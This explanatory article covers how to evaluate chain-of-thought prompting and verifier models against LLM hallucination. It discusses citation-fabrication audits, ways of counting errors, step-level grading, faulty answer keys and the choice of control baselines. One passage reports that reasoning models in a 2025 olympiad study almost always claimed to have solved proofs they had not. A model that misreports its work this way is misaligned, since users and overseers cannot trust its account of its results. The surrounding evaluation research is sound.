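# Verifier models and chain-of-thought prompting as defences against hallucination: how to judge the evidence from 2024 systems

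## What the two defences are and which models were tested

Chain-of-thought prompting and verification are two ways of reducing errors by large language models. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In verification, another component judges whether the answer is right. Developers use both, often together, against hallucination, which means generated content that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. This definition includes wrong sums and citations of papers that do not exist.

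### Why language models invent references and get sums wrong

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model learns these probabilities in training, first by predicting a vast body of human writing and later by being rewarded for answers that people or automatic graders prefer.

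That loop has no step for looking anything up. A closed-book model, which relies on what it learned in training without search or supplied documents, produces a reference the way it produces any other sentence. A title about heart failure makes some surnames more likely, and the title and surnames together make certain journals more likely. Aaron Tay of the Singapore Management University library explains that general-purpose chatbots synthesise plausible references from patterns in their training data. The result may be an invalid reference, meaning a citation to a work that does not exist or one with details that do not identify a real work. Studies differ on exactly what they count as invalid.

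The errors fit this account. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web search. In 7,581 replies, the model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it. The journal was right in 97.1% of these replies and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7% of those where it could be scored. When the list was wrong, the model typically had the first author right and made up the rest. This is probably because short citations in other papers always include the first author's name and hardly ever the fourth's, though the study did not test this.

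The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test in which models tended to abstain when asked about invented things but hallucinated far more often on niche subjects, such as rarely cited papers. The researchers attribute this to niche facts appearing only as fragments in training data, which are enough to prompt an answer but not to make it correct.

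Models make arithmetic errors for a different reason. A model that answers directly must write the first digit before it has written any of the working. In 47 × 86 = 4,042, for example, the first digit is 4 only because the partial products, 3,760 and 282, add up to more than 4,000. Models from 2024 could manage a product this small. Longer numbers require more carrying, but the model still has only a fixed amount of computation per token, so it often produces a number of about the right size with wrong digits in the middle.

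### Chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models

In chain-of-thought prompting, also called step-by-step prompting, the user adds an instruction such as "work through this step by step before you answer". Given 47 × 86, the model might then write that 47 × 80 is 3,760, that 47 × 6 is 282, and that the two add up to 4,042. Each intermediate result becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next token, so it doesn't have to do the whole calculation in one step. This might plausibly help with arithmetic, but it is much less obvious why it should help with a reference, since a model that never learned who wrote a paper cannot work the name out.

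A reasoning model does something similar without the instruction because its developer has trained it to produce long reasoning before its answer, usually by rewarding chains of reasoning that end in a correct result. An evaluator can choose whether to include a chain-of-thought prompt with each question, but a reasoning model reasons by default. Users can sometimes reduce this reasoning or turn it off.

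### Three kinds of verifier

A verifier is any component that judges whether an answer, or one step of it, is correct. The word covers three rather different things.

- A **prompted check** is a general language model asked to judge or revise an answer, either its own or another model's. An evaluator might paste GPT-4o's solution into Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ask whether it contains a mistake.
- A **trained verifier** is a model trained on labelled answers or steps to score their correctness. A developer collects thousands of solutions to mathematics problems, labels each right or wrong, and trains a model to predict the label for a solution it has not seen.
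- An **external check** is a test against something outside the model. For a reference this can be a search in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications; for a sum, a calculator.

Verifiers differ in where their information comes from. A calculator does not share the model's gaps in knowledge, but a second language model may well share them because it learned from much the same text. A result for one kind of verifier is therefore weak evidence about the others.

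### The 2024 systems

The core evidence on both defences comes from five systems or families of systems, all of which appeared within about seven months.

| System | Developer | Released | Trained to reason unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | February 2024 in preview, May 2024 generally | No |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024, new version in October 2024 | No |
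| Llama 3.1 | Meta | July 2024 | No |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | Yes |

Only o1-preview was a reasoning model, though the other four often wrote out their working on mathematics questions without being asked. Those four names each cover more than one model or version, so a study that gives only the family name doesn't identify which one it tested. Anthropic sold two different models as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times under the same name, and Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 each came in more than one size.

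Models in December 2026 are far stronger than the 2024 systems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Error rates measured on GPT-4o therefore apply only to that model, and new tests are needed to show whether a defence still helps current ones.

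### Non-existent citations in published papers

Invented references matter outside the laboratory because authors publish them. Several teams counted them in 2026. In the largest count, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which are archives of preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles.

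Zhao and colleagues searched for every cited title in two scholarly indexes and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove entries that were not academic works, repaired badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched. A final search in Google Scholar matched some of those. The remaining references could still include real works, because some references had failed to match even before chatbots existed, due to formatting errors or gaps in the indexes. The team therefore used the unmatched rate from before language models became widespread as a baseline and attributed only the excess to hallucination.

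The excess began to rise steeply in mid-2024. By August 2025 it was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Extending the estimate to the end of the year gives 146,932 hallucinated citations across the four collections in 2025. That total is approximate, because it is an estimated surplus, the final four months are a projection, and nobody confirmed the references one by one. Zhao and colleagues still consider it conservative, because they checked only titles and so missed references that pair a real title with invented authors.

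A Columbia University team published a stricter count of fabricated references in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The team's software fetched the record for each reference's stated identifier and compared it with the details given in the citing paper. If a mismatch remained after several filters, the software searched four databases for the title and classed the reference as fabricated only if none of them had it. Its precision, the share of flagged references that were correctly flagged, was 91%.

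The team found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. The share rose to one paper in 458 during 2025, and papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 had a rate of one in 277. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports a "more than 12-fold" rise based on the number of fake citations per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 in 2023 to about 57 in early 2026.

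Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their rates differ about twentyfold. The Columbia team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, compared with the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for August. Badalova and Mayr (2026) compare the two methods in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, and the difference in what each could catch probably explains most of the gap. The Columbia team verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed ID, the two standard identifiers, so it missed any invented reference with neither, and its figure is best read as a minimum. Badalova and Mayr also note that neither study proves a language model wrote any particular reference. The Columbia team names paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts, as another possible source.

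Smaller counts with more checking by hand show the same trend. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) found no non-existent citations in the 2021 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences, but 38 in 2025, spread over 13 of 353 papers. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but no paper disclosed using it for citations. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one non-existent citation at three large language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a rise from 3 to 17 verified cases between the 2025 and 2026 proceedings of one computing-education conference.

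It is unclear whether the numbers are still rising, because none of these counts covers papers published after the first months of 2026. Bienz and colleagues expected wholly invented citations to disappear as models improved, after trying and failing to get one from ChatGPT 5. At the end of November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried a headline suggesting that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". In the closed-book test by Topaz and colleagues, however, the five models first released in 2026 still fabricated 35.3% of their references, compared with 55.4% for all 26 models together. The test did not include models with web search, which may do much better, and its newest model dates from May.

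Human checking has not stopped hallucinated citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent citations submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained after peer review. A defence that works before a person sees the text is therefore appealing.

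### Two questions that evaluations merge

Saying that such a defence "works" can mean that it lowers the error rate, or that it lowers it more than the same effort put into something else would have. Readers often come away from an evaluation believing the second claim when only the first was tested.

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems with one answer to each (the numbers here are invented). A team then has it write eight answers to each problem and keeps the one that a trained verifier scores highest, a method called best-of-n selection. The model now gets 72 right. The error rate has fallen from 40% to 28%, so the first claim holds. But the team could instead have kept the most common of the eight answers, a method called self-consistency that uses no verifier. If that also gives 72, the improvement came from the extra answers and the verifier added nothing.

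Step-by-step prompting also makes answers longer, and therefore slower and more expensive. The same money might have bought several short answers, or one from a better model. For checking whether a cited paper exists, searching for its title in a database is an even cheaper alternative to asking a second model. Someone deciding whether to install a defence mostly needs to know whether it works better than such alternatives, and testing that requires a comparison in which both sides spend about the same.

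## Counting invalid references, wrong numbers and faulty logic

An evaluator has to decide what counts as an error before comparing two error rates. That decision alone can change the measured rate of invalid references from 12% to 50%. For calculations and proofs, the evaluator must also decide whether a right answer reached by bad reasoning counts as a success.

### Four tests for a reference

An evaluator can put four tests to a reference. In rough order of strictness, they are:

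1. The work exists, meaning that someone has published, presented or posted it.
2. The details are right, including the authors, title, journal, year and pages.
3. The link or identifier leads to that work, and not to an error page or another paper.
4. The work supports the claim that cites it.

Suppose that, of 100 references a model gives, 12 name works that do not exist, 30 name real works but have a wrong detail or link, 8 are accurate but do not support the claim, and 50 have none of these faults. An evaluator who checks only whether the works exist will report a "hallucination rate" of 12%. Checking the details as well raises the rate to 42%, and reading the sources to see whether they support the claims raises it to 50%. Some studies report the share of references to real works that have a wrong detail or link, which here is 30 out of 88, or 34%.

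The choice also affects how good a defence looks. Searching a database for each title could catch all 12 invented works, a perfect result on the existence test, but it would miss the other 38 faulty references.

A reference can fail one test and pass a stricter one. Two reviewers in *Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, needed a category for links that opened something other than the cited source but did contain the cited information. Recording the result of each test separately is therefore safer than stopping at the first failure. A reference that passes all four tests may still be a poor one. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, adds the question of whether the source is adequate for the reader's purpose, which depends on factors such as the study's design, age and population.

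### What the GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 studies counted

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers on general topics such as Brexit and the purpose of Stonehenge. They counted a cited work as real if they could find one whose title and authors both matched or nearly matched, so a wrong journal name was an error in a real reference. Before calling a reference fabricated, they looked through the journal issue in which it should have appeared. The matching rule is still in use, although their GPT-4 results are out of date.

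In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues applied nearly the same rule to GPT-4o in June 2025. They asked for six literature reviews on three mental disorders and got 176 references. Of these, 35 (19.9%) were fabricated, and 64 of the remaining 141 (45.4%) contained errors, so 99 of the 176 (56%) were faulty. In their abstract, however, they write that "nearly two-thirds" were fabricated or inaccurate. That is roughly the sum of 19.9% and 45.4%, which can't be added because they have different denominators.

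A working link is weak evidence that a reference is real. In the same study, GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs opened real articles on unrelated subjects. A program that checked only whether the links worked would have passed all 21.

In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT with GPT-5 in early 2026. They asked it 70 questions about orthopaedic guidelines, five times each. Web search was available, but they did not record when the system used it. They compared seven fields of every reference with its PubMed record and counted any discrepancy, however small, as an error.

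The table restates the results of all three studies as shares of all references, so that the columns add up.

| Study | Model | References | Do not exist | Exist, with an error | Any fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | 414 | 18% | 20% | 38% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | 176 | 20% | 36% | 56% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | GPT-5, search available | 2,736 | 7% | 44% | 51% |

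GPT-5 did much better than the older models when judged by whether its references existed, but worse than GPT-4 when judged by whether they contained any fault. The second result is hard to believe. The most likely explanation is that the three teams checked different fields. Walters and Wilder left links out of their error count. Linardon and colleagues included DOIs, which were the most common source of error. Bernstein and colleagues included the PubMed ID, which was wrong or missing in 37% of references. A team that checks more fields finds more faults, so the last column can't be used to rank the models.

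Evaluators can also count whole answers instead of references. Only 8% of the GPT-5 answers had a reference list with no errors. Answers contained about eight references each, and each reference had a roughly even chance of being correct, so if errors were independent, only about one answer in 256 (0.4%) would have had no errors in its list. The errors evidently cluster in some answers, so eight references from one answer give evaluators less information than eight from separate answers.

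### Whether the source supports the claim

The table doesn't show whether the cited papers support the text. Testing this takes much more work, since someone has to read each source. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) automated this check with a system called SourceCheckup.

The system starts with 1,200 web pages, 400 each from the Mayo Clinic's patient information, the physicians' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. GPT-4 writes one question from each page. The model under test answers the question and lists its sources. GPT-4 then splits the answer into separate statements, software downloads the sources, and GPT-4 checks whether each source supports each statement. On 284 pairs of statements and sources, its verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed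 with one another 85% of the time on average.

Wu and colleagues report three rates. Link validity is the share of web addresses that return a readable page. Statement support is the share of statements that at least one source in the same answer supports. Response support is the share of answers in which every statement is supported. In January 2024, GPT-4 with web search scored 99%, 69% and 54% on these measures. GPT-4 without search scored 69%, 42% and 23%, and Gemini Pro scored 41%, 14% and 8%.

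Search almost eliminated bad links but left nearly half of the answers with at least one unsupported statement. This was partly because the model with search cited no sources in more than 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for them. Doctors reviewed 110 of the model's statement-source pairs that the automatic judge had marked unsupported and agreed with the judge on 105, so most of the failures were not judging errors.

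The rule is lenient in that a statement passes if any source in the answer supports it, even one the model attached to a different sentence. It tests whether a source supports the statement, not whether the statement is true, so a false statement copied accurately from a bad web page passes. It also fails a true statement if no source in the answer supports it. The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), also concludes that models have significant limitations in producing trustworthy medical references.

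### How the wording of the request changes the rate

Most studies ask for an open list, such as five references on a topic, which lets the model choose familiar works. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), an audit of ten models, found signs that models do this. Among references that matched a real work, the median citation count ranged from 359 to 1,132 depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in the same fields.

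A request for one particular paper is harder for a model than a request for an open list of papers. Topaz and colleagues requested particular papers with their biomedical passages, so the model could not substitute a famous paper on the same subject. This may be one reason why they found such high fabrication rates. A fabrication rate measured on open lists is a poor guide to how a model will do when a user wants one particular paper.

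Fabrication rates also vary by topic. In the GPT-4o study by Linardon and colleagues, 6% of the references on major depression were fabricated, compared with 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, both of which have smaller literatures. In the older GPT-4 data, the rate also varied by type of work. 70% of the book chapters cited did not exist, compared with 8% of the books, though the sample included only 23 chapters.

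Limits on the year of publication have the largest measured effect. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) put 144 questions to four models without search, under five sets of instructions, and collected 17,443 references. When the prompt contained no special instructions, their software confirmed 23.5% of GPT-4o's references and 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's (the paper's text does not give the Claude version). When the prompt demanded works published within a range of years ending in 2025, the confirmed share fell to 1.9% for GPT-4o and 11.9% for Claude Sonnet.

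Fewer than 3% of the models' references were dated outside the required window. Most of the references inside it matched no known work, but a check on whether the output followed the instructions would have missed this.

Asking for more references (eight, in a structured survey) raised Claude Sonnet's share of confirmed references to 47.5%, the highest in the study, but made no clear difference for GPT-4o. When Zhao, Tang and Qian combined the survey format, the year limit and an instruction not to claim access to training documents, GPT-4o's share fell to 0.5%.

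Naser found that changing a single phrase had a similar effect. Requests for "recent and influential" references produced a hallucination rate of 74.1%, against 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" ones, and all ten models did worse on the recent works. Without a request for references, the same topical questions produced no formal citations in 3,030 answers. An evaluator can therefore change a model's measured rate substantially by changing the request, so two conditions are comparable only if they use the same one.

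### Match thresholds and gaps in databases

Nobody can look up 17,443 references by hand, so large audits use software that searches scholarly databases and scores how closely the best result matches. Zhao, Tang and Qian calculated the score as

*s* = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*,

where *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap in authors' surnames, *y* the agreement on the year and *v* the similarity of the journal or conference name, each between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.85 made a reference "existing" and a score below 0.60 made it "fabricated". Anything in between was "unresolved".

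A reference can be labelled "existing" even when some of its details are wrong. One with the right title, year and journal but half of the surnames wrong scores 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.90 and counts as existing. If all of the surnames are wrong, it scores 0.80 and becomes unresolved.

For GPT-4o with no special instructions, 28.1% of references were fabricated and 48.4% were unresolved, so its hallucination rate is 28% or 77% depending on whether unresolved references count as hallucinations. Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 100 references from the whole study by hand, including 35 that their software had left unresolved. Of those 35, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 remained unresolved even after a human search. If the same proportions held for GPT-4o's unresolved references, about 50% of all its references would be fabricated. This is a rough estimate because the 35 came from several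 models and conditions.

Naser's audit had no middle category, so its results depended on where the threshold was set. The software scored each match from 0 to 100 and classed everything below 80 as hallucinated. GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate was 45.3% at that threshold and 16.7% at a threshold of 65. Lowering the threshold also moved GPT-5-nano from second to fifth in the model ranking and Kimi K2.5 from sixth to tenth.

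The lower figure is probably closer to the share of works that do not exist. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references with scores between 65 and 79, and 71 of them were real, presumably most with garbled details. With the threshold at 80, the audit in effect checks whether a work exists and, partially, whether its details are correct, and it counts a failure on either check as a hallucination.

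Gaps in databases push the measured hallucination rate up too. Bernstein and colleagues classed a study as hallucinated if PubMed did not index it, so a real book chapter or engineering paper would count as an invention. The manual studies largely avoided this problem by searching several databases and then the publisher's own site. Automated audits can estimate the size of the problem by running known real references through the same software. If 5% of those fail to match, a similar share of the model's "fabricated" references may be due to gaps in the database. Zhao, Wang and colleagues applied the same idea in their audit of published papers by subtracting the rate of unmatched references from before chatbots.

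### Right answers from wrong steps

Calculations seem easier to score. The evaluator extracts the final answer, compares it with an answer key and counts the matches. This takes little work and needs no expert, but it doesn't check how the model reached the answer. For example, crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method almost never works.

Scoring each step catches such cases. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,400 worked solutions with labels for this purpose. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and from three harder collections. The models divided their working into paragraphs in different ways, so another model first re-divided each solution into comparable steps.

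Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then marked the earliest wrong step, or recorded that there was none. They ignored later steps because it is unclear whether a step that builds on an error should count as correct. For example, a model might find *x* = 2 when it should be 3, then correctly double it to 4. A step could be wrong because of a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification. Three annotators labelled each solution, and if they disagreed, the team added up to two more until three agreed.

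Among solutions with the correct final answer, the share that contained a wrong step rose sharply with difficulty:

| Problems | Solutions with the right final answer | Share with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 500 | 51.8% |

On grade-school problems, then, the final answer was a good guide to whether the reasoning was sound, but on the hardest set it was little better than chance. These figures describe open models from 2024 and count missing justifications as errors, so 51.8% is not a rate of miscalculation. The figures may also be too low, because Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because the annotators could not agree, and agreement was harder to reach on faulty solutions than on sound ones.

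The difference is easier to see in proofs because many have no final answer to compare. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the problems were released. Each model tried each problem four times. Two experienced judges graded every proof out of seven points, with partial credit, and classified its first failure as one of four types: faulty logic, an unproven assumption, a wrong overall approach, or an algebra or arithmetic error.

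The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven models scored 2.0 or less. Flawed logic was the most common failure, while most of the models were good at algebra and arithmetic. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Some of them did about as well as top human competitors in contests that grade only a numerical answer.

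That contrast has a confound, since olympiad problems are also harder than those in the numerical contests. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an overlapping team, removed it by scoring the same problems both ways. Human judges read the proofs in solutions that had reached the correct final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its accuracy when the proof had to be correct too, but OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. A test of final answers alone would have hidden most of this difference.

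Human graders also make mistakes. The thirteen judges in this study agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them graded. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*², which gives *p* of about 5%. But the judges' errors are probably not independent. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error, and two judges can easily overlook the same one. They would then agree despite both being wrong, so the true error rate may be higher than 5%.

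Whether to score only the final answer or also the reasoning depends on what the answer is for. Someone who needs only the total on an invoice can ignore the working if the total is right, but someone who will publish the argument or learn from it needs the reasoning to be sound too. An evaluation of step-by-step prompting should ideally score both, because the prompt might improve the answers without making the written reasoning any sounder.

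### Wrong answer keys

Final-answer scoring also depends on a correct answer key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found widespread label errors in popular benchmarks. They revised examples from fifteen of them to produce "platinum" versions with as few wrong or ambiguous items as possible. On these versions, leading models still failed some elementary word problems of the kind found in GSM8K.

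Wrong answer keys had helped to hide such failures. Suppose that 20 keys in a benchmark of 1,000 questions are wrong (again, the numbers are invented). A perfect model then scores 98%, and a model that makes ten real mistakes scores about 97%. Readers may blame the whole shortfall on wrong keys and conclude that both models have mastered the subject. Wrong keys therefore obscure differences near the top of the scale, which matter most for a defence meant to remove the last few errors.

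Faulty answer keys become a bigger problem as models overtake the people who write them. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists and converted the answers to numbers that a model could not easily guess. They at first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems that it had solved. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions to these problems, and every corrected solution agreed with the model. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Each faulty key would have lowered that score by two percentage points.

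After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues also found that two of their questions did not fully specify which conventions to use, so more than one number was defensible. They changed the answer key to accept the variants that had come up.

Wrong answer keys are especially harmful in evaluations of verifiers. If the key is wrong and the model is right, a verifier that passes the model's answer is correct, but the evaluation records a false acceptance, meaning a wrong answer that the verifier let through. A good verifier can therefore appear too lenient, particularly on hard problems, where keys are least reliable.

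The usual way to correct an answer key is to re-examine every question on which a strong model disagrees with it. This finds many errors, but it misses questions where the model and the key have the same wrong answer, so the corrections can only raise that model's score. Re-checking a random sample of the questions the model apparently got right would show how much the missed errors inflate its score.

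## Choosing a control condition for step-by-step prompting

Evaluators measure the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting by taking a model's accuracy when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and subtracting its accuracy in a control condition, where the prompt asks for the answer alone. The result therefore depends on what the model does in the control condition, and many models write out their working even when told not to.

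In a hypothetical example, a model solves 90% of problems when it reasons and 50% when it doesn't, so the gain from step-by-step prompting should be 40 percentage points. If the model also reasons on half of the problems in the control condition, despite being told to give only the answer, it scores 70% there. The measured gain falls to 20 points, even though the step-by-step prompt works just as well. A drug trial would underestimate a drug's effect in the same way if half of the placebo group took the drug.

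### Requested and forced baselines

In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that only four of the 20 published comparisons they examined had constrained the direct answer. In the other 16, the model could still reason in writing, whether researchers told it to give only a final answer, first showed it sample questions with bare answers, or just asked the question. Ariel and colleagues call this kind of control a requested baseline. In a forced baseline, the evaluator writes the start of the answer into the model's reply and cuts the model off a few words later, which leaves no room for reasoning.

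The experiment tested how much the choice of control condition matters by having each model answer every question in three ways. The chain-of-thought prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". The requested baseline asked for only the final answer, without any working. The forced baseline made the same request but also started the reply with the typesetting command that opens a box around the answer, and it let the model add at most 16 tokens (64 on one benchmark with longer answers).

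Ariel and colleagues' main panel was 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. They repeated the whole experiment on six larger models, and tested Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, on a sample of the questions with its reasoning mode off. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (a set of competition problems), BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language puzzles) and HotpotQA, where each answer combines facts from several Wikipedia passages. They ran HotpotQA last, to test whether their findings from the other three held. They averaged each model's gain over 24 prompt templates with different wording and layout, so that no single phrasing decided the result.

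### How often models reason when told not to

Ariel and colleagues counted a requested answer as long if it exceeded 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline. The share of long answers, *w*, averaged 43% on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

Some long answers contain no reasoning, since a model may just restate the question. A language model judge checked 2,525 of the requested answers for at least one step that the question did not state. It found such a step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of short answers. So *w* is an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

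Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models on both mathematics benchmarks, also reasoned when instructed not to. It gave long answers to 76% of the sampled questions on each benchmark, and all 80 long answers that the judge read contained a reasoning step.

### How the baseline changes which model gains most

The choice of baseline changes which models gain most because *w*, how often a model reasons in the requested baseline, varies so much between models. If *w* were the same for every model, all gains would shrink by the same proportion and the ranking would not change. Ariel and colleagues checked which model in every pair gained more under each baseline. The order reversed for 20% of pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500, 18% on BIG-Bench Hard and 21% on HotpotQA. Changing only the template reversed 4% to 8% of pairs on the first three benchmarks and 13% on HotpotQA.

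Some of these reversals matter little because the two models had nearly equal gains. But on MATH-500, 314 pairs of models had gains that differed by more than five points under both baselines, and 50 of those pairs still changed order.

The choice of baseline also changed conclusions about whole groups of models. An early claim was that larger models benefit more from chain-of-thought. On MATH-500, this held in seven of eight model series under the requested baseline but only four of eight under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series under the requested baseline and eight under the forced one.

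Showing the model five solved questions with bare answers before the real one (five-shot prompting) lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.7 points in the requested baseline but raised it by 2.9 points in the forced one. The bare answers almost stopped the models from reasoning on their own, cutting *w* from 43.7% to 4.0%. An evaluator with only the requested baseline would have concluded that examples confuse models, when they mostly made the models follow the instruction.

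### Correcting a gain for unrequested reasoning

An evaluator can estimate one gain from the other. Let *C* be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought, *F* its forced accuracy and *R* its requested accuracy. If long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, then

*R* = *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*,

and subtracting both sides from *C* gives

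*C* − *R* = (1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*).

The gain against the requested baseline is then the gain against the forced baseline multiplied by the share of short answers. Ariel and colleagues tested this on Qwen4-Max with the 398 MATH-500 questions that have numeric answers. Chain-of-thought prompting gained 16.0 points against the forced baseline and 2.7 against the requested one. With *w* at 0.79, the formula predicts a gain of 16.0 × 0.21 = 3.4 points against the requested baseline, within the 95% interval for the measured gain (1.5 to 3.9). The model's unrequested reasoning therefore explains most of the difference between the two gains.

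The table gives the results for the same model on 100 questions from each benchmark. For HotpotQA, *w* is the share of answers longer than 64 tokens.

| Benchmark | *w* | Gain against forced | Gain predicted against requested | Gain measured against requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
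| HotpotQA | 1% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The correction worked less well across the panel. It cut wrongly ordered pairs from 84 to 24 out of 406 on MATH-500, but only from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. The assumption about long answers is too generous for these weaker models. On the MATH-500 questions they answered at length, their accuracy was 38.0%, compared with 17.7% when forced and 46.9% with chain-of-thought. Their unrequested reasoning closed only about 70% of the gap between the forced and chain-of-thought scores, so the formula tends to underestimate their gain from requested reasoning.

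On HotpotQA, the correction failed for the panel, leaving 88 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 84 without the correction. One reason is that many answers there are long names, so length is a poor sign of reasoning. Only 20% of answers over 16 tokens contained a reasoning step, and raising the cutoff to 64 tokens missed 87% of the answers that contained one.

The other reason is that chain-of-thought hardly helped on HotpotQA, with an average gain of 0.9 points against the requested baseline and −1.3 against the forced one. Since 1 − *w* lies between 0 and 1, no value of *w* can turn a negative gain into a positive one. The correction is useful only where reasoning clearly helps and a bare answer is short.

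### Which baseline answers which question

The forced baseline suits a researcher who wants to know whether writing out its working makes a model more accurate. The requested baseline shows what a user gains by replacing one prompt with another, which is useful to a company whose software currently asks for only the final answer. Neither baseline quite matches the situation of someone who just types a question into a chat window. When Ariel and colleagues left out any instruction about working, every model on GSM8K answered at length every time, so adding "think step by step" could have changed little.

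Choosing models with the wrong baseline can reduce accuracy. Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that can use chain-of-thought on only a third of its models and wants to pick those that gain most. If the team ran its models with a request for the final answer but picked them by their gains over the forced baseline, it lost an extra 8.8 points of accuracy per chosen model on GSM8K and 13.1 on MATH-500. The opposite mistake lost 2.4 to 3.0 points on the three main benchmarks. A team that doesn't yet know how it will run its models can split its trial, using the requested baseline for half of the questions and the forced one for the rest. On all four benchmarks, in trials of 100 questions, this gave a smaller worst-case loss than using either baseline alone.

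### Whether forcing an answer handicaps the model

In training, models mostly learn to begin and finish their own replies. An evaluator who forces an answer by starting the reply and then interrupting it might confuse the model as well as stop it from reasoning. The forced-answer score would then be too low, and the measured gain from step-by-step prompting would be too high.

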